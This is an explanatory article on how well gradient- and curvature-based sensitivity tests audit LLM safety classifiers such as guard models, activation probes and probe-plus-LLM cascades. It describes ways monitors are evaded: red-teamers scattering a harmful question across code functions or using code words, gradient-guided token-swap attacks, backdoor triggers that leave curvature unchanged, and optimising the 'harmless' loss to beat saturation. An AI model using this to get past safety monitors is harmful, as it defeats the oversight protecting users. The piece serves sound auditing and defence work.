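# How reliable gradient-based sensitivity tests are as audits of safety classifiers

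## Safety classifiers and what it means for one to be robust

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, or another model's internal activity, as harmful or harmless. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs) to the public run classifiers alongside them because training alone has not made LLMs refuse harmful requests reliably. When the classifier flags an exchange, the system can block the request, cut the reply short or pass the exchange to a more thorough check. A classifier used this way on a running system is also called a monitor.

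A classifier can do well on ordinary test data and still change its decision when someone alters the input slightly, so auditors want to know how robust its decisions are. One family of tests that require little compute measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the input, using gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each input coordinate changes) and curvature (how fast those rates change). What auditors can learn from such a test depends on how the classifier turns text into a decision and on which sense of "robust" they mean.

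### The classifiers in use

A guard model is an LLM fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to judge prompts or replies. The comparison table in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists guard models from Llama Guard (2023, 7 billion parameters) to YuFeng-XGuard (2026), whose smaller version has 0.6 billion. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two forms of Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The generative form, trained on over 1.19 million samples, receives instructions and a conversation and writes its verdict as text: safe, controversial or unsafe, plus a category of harm. The streaming form has an extra output layer that labels every token (a word or a piece of one) while the guarded model is still writing.

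Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first used separate classifiers for prompts and replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both on synthetic examples that an LLM generated from a written list of permitted and restricted topics. The reply classifier produces a score after each token and stops the reply as soon as a score passes the threshold.

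Activation probes are far smaller. Each layer of an LLM computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes, and a probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that takes those vectors as input. The LLM computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that Google DeepMind trained to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and report that their findings informed the probes the company has deployed in Gemini. Another option is to ask an LLM directly whether a passage contains, say, harassment. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tried both approaches on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Asking worked reasonably well with no training data, but probing methods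 did better once they had enough labelled examples.

A cascade combines a stage that uses little compute with one that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which a linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from a smaller Claude model. The final score for an escalated exchange is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Google DeepMind's version has two thresholds. The probe's result is final when its score is very low or very high, and an LLM classifies the cases in between, about 8% of them in one configuration. In both designs, an input that the probe scores low enough never reaches the stronger model.

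### From text to flag

Suppose a user types a question. A tokenizer cuts it into tokens, and a lookup table replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers. Up to this point the input is discrete: one token or another, nothing in between. From the embeddings onward everything is continuous arithmetic, which is what makes gradients possible. The layers of the network transform the embeddings into activations, and a last linear step collapses these into a single raw score, the logit z. For a linear probe on an activation vector a, with learned weights w and offset b, that step is z = w·a + b. The sigmoid function then turns the logit into a probability:

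p = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95, and a logit of 8 gives about 0.9997. The system flags the input if p exceeds a threshold t.

The same rule works directly on the logit. Rearranging the formula gives p/(1 − p) = exp(z), so p > t holds exactly when

z > log(t/(1 − t))

The logit threshold is 0 for t = 0.5, log 99 (about 4.6) for t = 0.99, and about 6.9 for t = 0.999. An input's logit margin is the distance between its logit and this threshold. With t = 0.99, an input at z = 8 has a margin of 3.4 and an input at z = 5 has a margin of 0.4, although their probabilities (0.9997 and 0.9933) differ by less than 0.007.

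A guard model that writes its verdict as text doesn't output z directly, but an auditor who can see its token probabilities can construct one. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* for LLMs prompted to act as monitors. They gave the model two possible continuations, one for each verdict, and normalised their likelihoods to sum to 1. If the log-likelihoods are u (harmful) and v (harmless), the harmful verdict's normalised likelihood is exp(u)/(exp(u) + exp(v)), which equals 1/(1 + exp(−(u − v))), so u − v is the logit.

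Qwen3Guard has three labels, so someone must also decide whether "controversial" counts as safe or unsafe. Strict mode counts it as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The choice considerably changes the model's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms), even though the weights are the same. On prompts from the ToxicChat test set, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis test set, strict mode scores higher, with 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode.

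Operators set a classifier's threshold mostly by how many false alarms they will tolerate. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of it would block about 10,000 conversations in every million. Sharma and colleagues reported a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on real traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues regarded even that as a limit on deployment. For their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. To set a threshold this way, an operator scores a large batch of ordinary conversations and picks a value that only the tolerated fraction exceeds. Cunningham and colleagues' finished system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of errors on a validation set, giving the most weight to false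 alarms on benign traffic.

Neither procedure tends to move the threshold towards p = 0.5. When the operator recalibrates the threshold, every logit margin shifts by the same amount, but the weights and every input's logit stay the same.

Stricter thresholds reduce detections as well as false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained caught only about 43% of the conversations they had labelled high-stakes, and the best LLM monitor caught about 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the LLM monitors could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. A probe can run at a much higher false-alarm rate as the first stage of a cascade, where a false alarm only triggers a second check.

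### Robust radius and robust accuracy

The robust radius of a classifier at an input is the size of the smallest change to that input that flips the decision. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) formally defines it as the "robustness radius". If the radius is r, no attack can succeed with a change smaller than r.

Measuring the size of a change requires a norm, which is a rule for calculating its length. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm as part of the robustness specification. For language, the specification must also include the space in which the change is measured, because a distance between embeddings and a distance between activations are different quantities.

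For a linear probe with weights w and margin m, the radius in the ℓ2 norm is exactly |m|/‖w‖. Adding a change δ to the activations moves the logit by w·δ, so the shortest δ that reduces the margin to zero is parallel to w. With a margin of 3.4 and weights of length 0.5, the radius is 6.8. This radius only measures changes to the activation vector, and there may be no text that would produce the shifted activations.

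Deep networks have no such formula. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, studied sentiment and news classifiers and defined the radius as the distance in embedding space to the decision boundary. Computing it exactly is NP-hard and impractical for networks of realistic size, so they computed lower and upper bounds instead. For the lower bound, they replaced the network's nonlinear functions with linear bounds and proved that no flip exists within a certain distance. For the upper bound, they searched for word substitutions that flipped the decision, since the radius cannot exceed the distance to a known flip.

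Attacks can only give an upper bound on a classifier's robustness. When an attack fails, either the classifier is robust or the attack was weak, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard evaluations cannot distinguish the two.

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the fraction of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and keeps labelling correctly under every change of size up to ε. At ε = 0 it equals plain accuracy, and it never rises as ε grows. Two models' robust accuracy curves may cross, so their ranking at one budget may not hold at another. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ budget for ten image classifiers trained on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places in the ranking.

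For a safety classifier, it also makes sense to compute robust accuracy separately on harmful inputs. An attacker wants to push a flagged input below the threshold and has little use for getting a harmless one flagged, so the average over both kinds could be high even when robust accuracy on harmful inputs is low.

### Three questions an auditor may ask

The robust radius in embedding or activation space shows whether a tiny numerical change flips the classifier's decision, which is the question gradient tests address. However, most points within a given distance of a text's embedding don't correspond to any text. La Malfa and colleagues note that this region contains meaningful sentences along with strings that are neither grammatical nor sensible. A small radius may therefore reflect a flip that no typed input could cause.

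One test of robustness is whether rewording a text without changing its meaning flips the classifier's verdict. Rewordings are discrete changes, so edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements, can be a more natural measure of their size than a norm. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) gives the example of a spam filter that lets an email through after one seemingly unimportant word is removed. In one of La Malfa and colleagues' cases, swapping a single country name between "U.S." and "China" moved an article from science and technology to world news, though its main topic had not changed. A thorough paraphrase can be far from the original in embedding space and still mean exactly the same thing, so even a large radius gives no assurance that the verdict will stay the same.

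In one sense, a classifier is robust if a determined adversary can't find an input that flips its decision. The adversary need not keep the change small or preserve the wording. Red-teamers (people hired to attack a system) got past Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers by scattering a harmful question across the functions of a piece of code and telling the model to reassemble it. Others had the model use innocent code words for chemicals. These inputs are far from the original request in any norm. The attacker gets a less capable model, though, as two attacks of this type cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

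Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that judges each reply together with its prompt, and later put the full cascade through an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. In about 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers found one serious vulnerability but no method that worked on all eight target questions. This is good evidence of robustness against those attackers, but not necessarily against others. Participants in the paid programme had also found no jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system that worked on every question at close to full detail, but expert red-teamers from outside the programme then found universal ones, with substantial effort and automated tools. Kramár and colleagues say that the techniques behind their own probes do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, meaning attacks adjusted to the particular defence.

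These questions also call for different access.

| Question | Least access needed | What more access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does a tiny numerical change flip the decision? | Weights, so that the auditor can alter embeddings or activations and compute gradients | – |
| Does a rewording flip it? | Labels | Scores show near misses as well as flips |
| Does a determined adversary find a flip? | Labels | Scores and weights guide the search and make attacks stronger |

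An auditor who sees only labels learns which side of the threshold an input falls on, but not the margin. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, uses only Qwen3Guard's labels, which it extracts from the model's written answers by pattern matching, even though the weights are public. An auditor who sees the score p can recover the logit as log(p/(1 − p)), unless p has been rounded to 1, and can then compute the margin if the threshold is known.

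Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need access to a system's weights, activations and gradients, because this permits stronger attacks and far more scrutiny than queries alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least query access, because query results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. These positions are compatible, and an auditor who has the weights should still check any finding against actual text.

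### Why gradient tests attract auditors

Gradient-based tests are attractive mainly because they need little computation. Computing the gradient at one input takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, and standard software does the differentiation automatically. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses the gradient at the input to estimate how fast a network's output can change. CLEVER, a more careful method in the same paper, takes the largest gradient among 100 sampled neighbours. Scionis and colleagues count up to 7,566 passes for AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks on image classifiers. Human red-teaming is far more expensive still.

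Gradient tests also don't require a collection of attacks, which makes them convenient for a new classifier that nobody has attacked yet. They return one number per input, which an auditor can average, rank or put in a compliance report.

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) shows that tests needing much less compute can substitute for red-teaming. Its proxies predicted how LLMs would fare against a full set of attacks with a rank correlation of 0.94, using a thousandth of the compute. But the proxies were plain harmful requests and actual attacks on the embeddings, and the models were LLMs rather than classifiers, so the result doesn't directly support using gradient norms to audit classifiers.

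There is a need for a robustness test that takes little compute. In 2025 another Anthropic team, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that probes and partly retrained models could detect requests for bioweapons information about as well as classifiers that use much more compute. They said explicitly that they had not studied how any of these monitors held up against adaptive attacks aimed at them. Their adversarial test prompts came from people who had been attacking other classifiers and knew nothing of these, and the team warned that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack. The test data included about 6,500 harmful prompts alongside harmless ones. An auditor with the weights could compute a gradient for each prompt with one backward pass, without hiring red-teamers.

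## What gradient, curvature and sensitivity tests measure

Before running a gradient test on a safety classifier, an auditor has to choose which number to differentiate and which variables to differentiate it with respect to. The number can be the logit z, the probability p or the loss (the penalty that training is designed to reduce). The variables are usually the token embeddings or, for a probe, the activations. Let x be the vector of all the variables that the auditor perturbs. For a 100-token prompt with 4,096 numbers in each embedding, x has 409,600 coordinates.

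### The input gradient

The auditor runs the classifier on the text to get the logit z, then backpropagates from z to the embeddings to get the input gradient ∇z. The gradient's length, g = ‖∇z‖, is the simplest sensitivity score. If g = 0.1, moving the embeddings a very short distance s changes the logit by at most about 0.1s.

The gradients of p and of the loss follow from the chain rule. For an input labelled harmful, with the usual loss −log p, they are

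∇p = p(1 − p)∇z

∇loss = −(1 − p)∇z

All three gradients lie along the same line, but their lengths differ. The gradient of p is the logit gradient multiplied by p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1 (saturation). At z = 3, where p is about 0.95, a logit gradient of length 0.5 corresponds to a probability gradient of length about 0.023. A small gradient of p therefore doesn't by itself show that a decision is stable.

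For estimating a radius the logit is the natural choice, because the margin is a distance in logits too.

### From a gradient to a radius

Close to x, the logit behaves almost like a linear function:

z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + ∇z·δ

Suppose the classifier flags x with a logit margin m. To first order, a change δ brings the logit down to the threshold when ∇z·δ = −m. Among all changes of ℓ2 length r, the one pointing directly against the gradient lowers the logit most, by rg, where g is the ℓ2 length of ∇z. The shortest change that reaches the threshold therefore has a length of about m/g. With m = 2 and g = 0.1, the estimate is 20.

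If the auditor measures δ in another norm, the norm of the gradient has to change as well. Under an ℓ∞ limit, every coordinate may move by up to r. The most effective δ then moves each coordinate by r against the sign of its own derivative, which lowers the logit by r times the sum of the absolute derivatives. In general the divisor is the dual norm of the gradient, written ‖∇z‖* and defined as the largest value that ∇z·δ can take when δ has length 1:

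r ≈ m/‖∇z‖*

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) gives the corresponding result for the loss, in which the highest loss within distance ε of x is the loss at x, plus ε times the length of its gradient there, plus an error of order ε².

For a linear probe measured in activation space, the gradient is w at every point, so the estimate equals the exact radius, m/‖w‖. *FLIP* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, notes that a linear formula gives the exact shift in the logits when the change is made to the final hidden state, because only one linear output layer follows. The formula is only an approximation for a change at an earlier layer, which also passes through the later layers.

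When a guard model writes its verdict using one token for "harmful" and another for "harmless", the difference between the two tokens' log-likelihoods is also linear in the final hidden state. The difference between the verdicts' log-likelihoods is no longer linear if several tokens count towards each verdict.

Deep networks can be far from linear over the distances that attacks move an input. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports two attacks on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, left the classifier correct on 38.0% of images. PGD, which takes 20 smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each, left it correct on 0.2% with the same limit on how much each image could change. A single step based on the starting gradient therefore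 failed on well over a third of the images that could be misclassified within that limit.

The team then fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool it). Afterwards, the network classified 61.0% of inputs correctly under FGSM, which uses one gradient, and 56.9% under PGD, which uses twenty, so one gradient had become nearly as informative as twenty.

### Random noise

Noise tests need no gradients. The auditor draws a random direction, adds a vector of length ε in that direction to x, recomputes z and records the change. The auditor repeats this, for example 100 times, and reports the average or largest absolute change.

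Random noise is a weak test because, in high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. In d dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√d. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put it at about 0.02 for their images, which have 3,072 coordinates. For the 100-token prompt it is 1/640. If g = 0.1 and the logit is roughly linear, noise of length 20 typically moves the logit by about 0.003, while a change of the same length directly against the gradient lowers it by 2. Reporting the largest of 100 draws instead of the average raises the noise figure only about threefold. A classifier can therefore pass a noise test easily even if a much smaller change in another direction would flip its decision.

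Averaging sensitivity over inputs can also hide fragility. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines local sensitivity as the change in a model's output distribution under small changes to the input. It proves that if a model is robust, the largest local change must be small on average over inputs. Its proof of the converse requires a bound that holds uniformly over inputs. A fragile model can therefore still have the low average that an auditor reports.

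An auditor can also run a noise test that cannot fail. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that, for any classifier, when a change to an image flips its label, the margin was at most √2 times the length of the resulting change in the logit vector. If the auditor measures how far the logits moved and then confirms that inputs with margins above this bound kept their labels, the result is guaranteed and gives no information about the classifier.

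### Computing curvature

The Hessian H, the matrix of all second derivatives of z, describes the logit's curvature at x. For the 100-token prompt it would have about 168 billion entries, so auditors don't write it out. They compute its product with a chosen vector v of length 1, which takes only two gradients:

Hv ≈ (∇z(x + hv) − ∇z(x))/h

Here h is a small step size. Automatic differentiation can also give the exact product, by differentiating the single number ∇z·v.

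The auditor can use these products alone to find the top eigenvalue of H, which is the strongest curvature in any direction. In power iteration, the auditor starts with a random v, computes Hv, rescales it to length 1 and repeats with the result as the new v. The vector gradually turns towards the direction of strongest curvature, and v·Hv converges to the eigenvalue. Twenty rounds require about as much computation as twenty extra gradients.

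Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, whatever its sign. The sign matters for a flagged input because negative curvature bends the logit down towards the threshold, while positive curvature bends it away. The Lanczos algorithm, which Granziol used, combines the vectors from every round, so it can estimate both the most positive and the most negative eigenvalues.

The choice of step size h affects what the test measures. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The logits of such a network are piecewise linear in the input, so the exact Hessian is zero almost everywhere, even if the gradient changes sharply a short distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore used a finite h to measure how the gradient changes over a neighbourhood of the size that attacks use.

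It also matters whose curvature the auditor reports. Granziol splits the Hessian of a squared loss into the outer product of the output's gradient with itself and a second term that contains the output's own Hessian. The log loss on a harmful input splits in a similar way:

∇²loss = p(1 − p)∇z∇zᵀ − (1 − p)H

A linear probe's logit has zero Hessian (H = 0), but its loss still has curvature p(1 − p)‖w‖² in the direction of w, the logit's gradient. A curvature score computed on the loss therefore partly measures the gradient again.

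Multiplying every logit by ten also multiplies the gradient and the Hessian by ten, without changing how bent the function is. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) therefore use normalised curvature, which is the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue divided by the gradient's length plus a small constant. They found that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature was nearly the same on both. An auditor who measures gradients on the classifier's own training data could therefore greatly underestimate its sensitivity on new inputs.

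### The curvature-corrected bound

A gradient at x can support a guarantee only with a limit on how fast the gradient may grow. Let g be the ℓ2 length of ∇z at x, and suppose that no eigenvalue of H exceeds K in absolute value anywhere in a ball around x. Now move away from x in a straight line, in any direction. At the start, the logit falls at a rate of at most g. The rate can increase by at most K per unit of distance, so at distance s it is at most g + Ks. Adding up these rates, the logit has fallen by at most gs + Ks²/2 in total, and the decision holds as long as this is less than m. Solving the quadratic equation gives the distance up to which the decision is safe:

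r = (−g + √(g² + 2Km))/K

As K approaches 0, the expression approaches m/g, the first-order estimate. With m = 2, the values are:

| Curvature limit K | r when g = 0.1 | r when g = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | unlimited |
| 0.01 | 12.4 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When the curvature limit K is 1, reducing the gradient norm from 0.1 to 0 extends the guaranteed radius only from 1.9 to 2.0, so a low gradient norm has almost no effect on what the auditor can guarantee at a limit this large.

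The limit K must hold over the whole ball, so measuring the curvature at x is not enough to establish it. Suppose that along some direction the margin at distance s is 2 − 0.1s up to s = 1, and that beyond s = 1 it falls by a further 14.8(s − 1)³. At x the gradient has length 0.1 and the curvature is zero, so the formula gives a radius of 20, but the decision flips at s = 1.5. An auditor who had proved only that the curvature is zero out to distance 1 could claim a radius of 1. Measuring curvature at more points doesn't establish K either, because the largest value found is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

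A simpler guarantee comes from limiting the gradient itself. If the gradient's length is at most L everywhere in the ball, no change smaller than m/L that stays inside the ball can flip the decision. The smallest such L is the local Lipschitz constant, which the CLEVER score estimates from gradients at sampled points. For classifiers with several labels, such as Qwen3Guard, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* shows that no change of size ε flips the label if the margin exceeds √2·Lε, where L now limits how fast the whole vector of logits can change.

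### Training for low curvature

Most research on input curvature has aimed to build robust image classifiers rather than audit them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first computed the Hessian's eigenvalues at 100 test images before and after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, and found that curvature fell sharply. To explain why this might matter, they derived a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the classification. The bound uses the formula above, with the loss in place of the logit and the top eigenvalue at x in place of K. The derivation assumes that the loss is exactly quadratic around x, so for a real network the result is an estimate rather than a certificate.

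They also derived an upper bound, which equals the lower bound when the gradient points along the direction of strongest curvature. The average cosine between those two directions was 0.43 for the ordinary network and 0.90 after the fine-tuning, so the theory fits best for networks that are already robust.

They then tested whether low curvature causes robustness. Their method, CURE, penalises the difference between the gradient at x and the gradient a short step away, and never trains on adversarial examples. Under a 20-step attack at twice the earlier budget, a normally trained ResNet-18 (a standard image network) classified 0.0% of images correctly, compared with 36.3% for the CURE network and 43.7% for a network trained throughout on adversarial examples. CURE reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 94.9% to 81.2%. Against a larger CURE network, an attack that uses no gradients did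 no better than the gradient attacks, so CURE probably didn't just hide the gradients. These results are good evidence that reducing curvature can make a network more robust. They also warn that small gradients can give false reassurance.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, supplied the missing guarantee for small networks. They bound curvature over the entire input space by combining the norms of the network's weight matrices with limits on the first and second derivatives of its activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers). With this bound, a computer can efficiently solve a relaxed version of the search for the nearest flip, and the solution is a certificate. When the solution lies exactly on the decision boundary, it is provably the nearest flip. This happened for 44.17% of test inputs in a two-layer network trained with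 a curvature penalty on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

For normally trained networks, the curvature certificate weakens with depth. Its average certified radius was 0.485 with two layers, 0.069 with three and 0.005 with four. CROWN, an earlier method that bounds slopes instead of curvature, gave 0.284, 0.246 and 0.195 on the same networks, so the curvature certificate was better only for the two-layer network. Adding a light curvature penalty during training raised the curvature certificates to 0.85, 1.08 and 1.05, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

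A certificate that shrinks roughly tenfold with each added layer would be useless for a guard model, which has dozens of layers. Singla and Feizi tried bounding curvature only near the input, which helped in two-layer networks but not significantly in deeper ones. Their method also requires smooth activation functions, with a partial workaround for two-layer ReLU networks. It looks much more practical for a small nonlinear probe.

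Srinivas and colleagues went after curvature through the architecture, with smoother activation functions and limits on how much each layer can amplify its input. They prove a bound on how much the output can change, and it again depends on the maximum normalised curvature over all inputs. Their experiments on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) separate the effects of gradient and curvature better than the earlier work does:

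| Training | Average gradient norm | Average normalised curvature | Accuracy under attack, size 0.1 | Accuracy under attack, size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature architecture | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Both | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Reducing curvature to a quarter of its original value without changing the gradient barely helped. Adding the low-curvature architecture to a gradient penalty gained about 2 points at the smaller attack size and nearly 5 at the larger one. This pattern is expected from the derivation above, since the curvature term grows with the square of the distance.

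Later work has mostly looked for ways to reduce curvature with less computation, or has qualified the idea that lower curvature is better. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that computing or penalising the input Hessian often makes training about four times slower. It proves, under some assumptions, that reducing curvature with respect to a network's weights during training also reduces curvature with respect to its inputs. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied the activation function and found that the loss was flattest when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. That experiment measured curvature with respect to the weights, so it doesn't directly show how the input Hessian behaves.

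Granziol's study of backdoors is more worrying for auditors. In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants mislabelled training examples so that a trigger in the input changes the model's output. In a mathematical model of very wide networks, the trigger's effect on the output can stay large while the input curvature it causes falls to zero. This happens when the network represents the triggered input and the planted examples almost identically. In his image experiments, the attack began to succeed before the top eigenvector of the Hessian showed any trace of the trigger.

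### Why text is harder

All of these tests assume that x can move a little. In text it cannot, because replacing one token with another moves x from one embedding to another in a single jump. The gradient still provides an estimate of what the jump does. If a token with embedding e gives way to one with embedding e′, the change in x is e′ − e, and the first-order estimate of the change in the logit is

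(e′ − e)·∇z

*HotFlip* (2017) introduced this idea to attack character-level text classifiers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the embedding form above to choose which tokens to replace in an LLM's written reasoning.

Again, the estimate is attractive because it takes little compute. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the exact calculation needs a forward pass for every possible swap. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 10 million forward passes, while the estimate needs one backward pass. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies the same shortcut to reward models, which score an LLM's replies during training, to find out how much each token contributes to the score.

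If g = 0.1, K = 1 and the new token's embedding lies at a distance of 3 from the old one, the linear estimate of the change in the logit is at most 0.3. The curvature term allows an error of up to 4.5, so the estimate may have the wrong sign.

*ADAPT* (2026), which searched for prompts that activate chosen features inside an LLM, compared such estimates with real changes in loss. It examined the estimate used by GCG, an attack that ranks token swaps by gradient and then tests promising ones with forward passes. The swaps with the best gradient scores contained a disproportionate share of the real improvements, but improvements were spread almost evenly across the middle of the ranking, where the gradient was a poor guide to which swaps would work. The estimate also favoured certain common tokens and consistently undervalued others that reduced the loss. An auditor can reasonably use it to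 pick candidates for testing, but low scores are weak evidence that no swap would flip the classifier.

Guarantees in embedding space have the same gap. If the nearest other token is at a distance of 3 and the certified radius is 1.9, the certificate covers no text except the original. Insertions and deletions are a bigger problem because they change the number of embeddings, which leaves no obvious distance to measure. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) replaces each token with one of its nearest neighbours in embedding space instead of taking infinitesimal steps. It then tests whether the distribution of the model's outputs has shifted, which requires no gradients.

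Complete rewordings change many tokens at once. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested a first-order estimate on such rewordings, using multiple-choice questions rather than safety verdicts. The LLM Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the 500 original questions correctly. The team then tested six published rewrites of each of those 399 questions, 2,394 in all, and the model answered 193 of the rewrites incorrectly. To predict how much each rewrite would reduce the margin, they multiplied the shift in activations halfway through the model by the gradient of the margin at that layer. They compared this predicted loss with the margin available.

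The predicted loss almost never exceeded the margin, so the estimate predicted hardly any of the 193 failures. When used to rank rewrites by risk, it scored 0.683, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original margin alone, with no gradient, scored 0.869. Combining the margin with the size of the shift and its measured growth through the later layers raised the score to 0.907, though each growth measurement applies to only one pair of inputs and does not limit how much the shift could grow for others.

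Hu and colleagues reject only this approximation, which used one layer and one token position. When they averaged gradients along the path between the original and the shifted activation, instead of using the gradient at one end, they predicted the effect of transplanting the shifted activation more accurately. A larger discrepancy with the effect of the full rewrite remained, because a rewrite also changes the activations at every other position that the model draws on.

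## How saturated probabilities make a fragile classifier look stable

Even without long distances or strong curvature, a gradient test can fail if the auditor differentiates the probability p instead of the logit z. The result then depends heavily on how confident the classifier is. If its probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, its gradients are tiny on nearly every input, including inputs where a small change would flip the decision. This is one form of gradient masking, which is any condition that makes gradients uninformative even though a small change to the input would flip the decision.

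### Why the slope disappears

The gradient of p is p(1 − p)∇z, where p(1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid. The slope peaks at 0.25 when z = 0. When |z| is large, the slope is close to exp(−|z|), so each additional unit of |z| shrinks the gradient of p by a factor of about 2.7. At z = 8 the slope is about 0.0003.

The curvature of p shrinks in the same way. Differentiating p(1 − p)∇z with the product rule gives

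∇²p = p(1 − p)[(1 − 2p)∇z∇zᵀ + H]

where H is the Hessian of the logit. The term with ∇z∇zᵀ comes from the bend in the sigmoid and H comes from the bend in the network, and p(1 − p) multiplies both. An auditor who finds a small gradient of p and measures the curvature of p as a further check will probably find another small number, even if H is large.

Some auditors differentiate the training loss, because standard software already computes it. Write y = 1 for an input labelled harmful and y = 0 for one labelled harmless. The earlier formulas for harmful inputs then extend to both labels of this loss, which is called cross-entropy:

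∇loss = (p − y)∇z

∇²loss = p(1 − p)∇z∇zᵀ + (p − y)H

When the classifier is confident and right, p − y is nearly zero, and so are both derivatives. When it is confident and wrong, p − y is nearly 1 or −1, so the loss gradient is about as large as the logit gradient.

Suppose a classifier has logit gradients of length 8 and logits of 12 or −12 on all of 1,000 test inputs, and gets 20 of them wrong. The average length of the loss gradient is 0.16, and the 20 errors contribute more than 99.9% of the total. The auditor has in effect measured the error rate and learned almost nothing about the 980 correct decisions. If the auditor has no labels and uses the classifier's own verdict as the label y, the loss gradient is close to zero on the errors too.

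An attacker can easily get around saturation by lowering the loss for "harmless" instead of raising the loss for "harmful". When the classifier flags a prompt with p near 1, the "harmful" loss, −log p, has almost no gradient, but the "harmless" loss, −log(1 − p), has the gradient p∇z, which is almost the full gradient of the logit z. This works provided the software computes the logarithm from the logit and not from a p that it has already rounded to 1.

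### Two classifiers in the wrong order

Suppose two linear classifiers each have a probability threshold of 0.5, which is a logit of 0. At some harmful input, classifier A has a logit of z = 12 and a logit gradient of length 8. Classifier B has z = 1 and a logit gradient of length 0.25. Because both are linear, the first-order radius is exact, and it is 12/8 = 1.5 for A and 1/0.25 = 4 for B. An attacker has to move the input more than two and a half times as far to flip B as to flip A.

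The probability gradients give the opposite ranking, with B 1,000 times more sensitive than A. For A, p is 0.999994, so p(1 − p) is about 0.0000061 and the gradient of p has length 0.000049. For B, p is 0.731, so p(1 − p) is 0.197 and the gradient has length 0.049.

The auditor might then estimate a radius by treating p as linear. For A, dividing the distance from p to the threshold, 0.5, by 0.000049 gives a radius of about 10,000, but the true radius is 1.5. For B, the same calculation gives 4.7, not far from the true 4.

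The estimate for A is so bad because the slope of p changes enormously on the way to the threshold:

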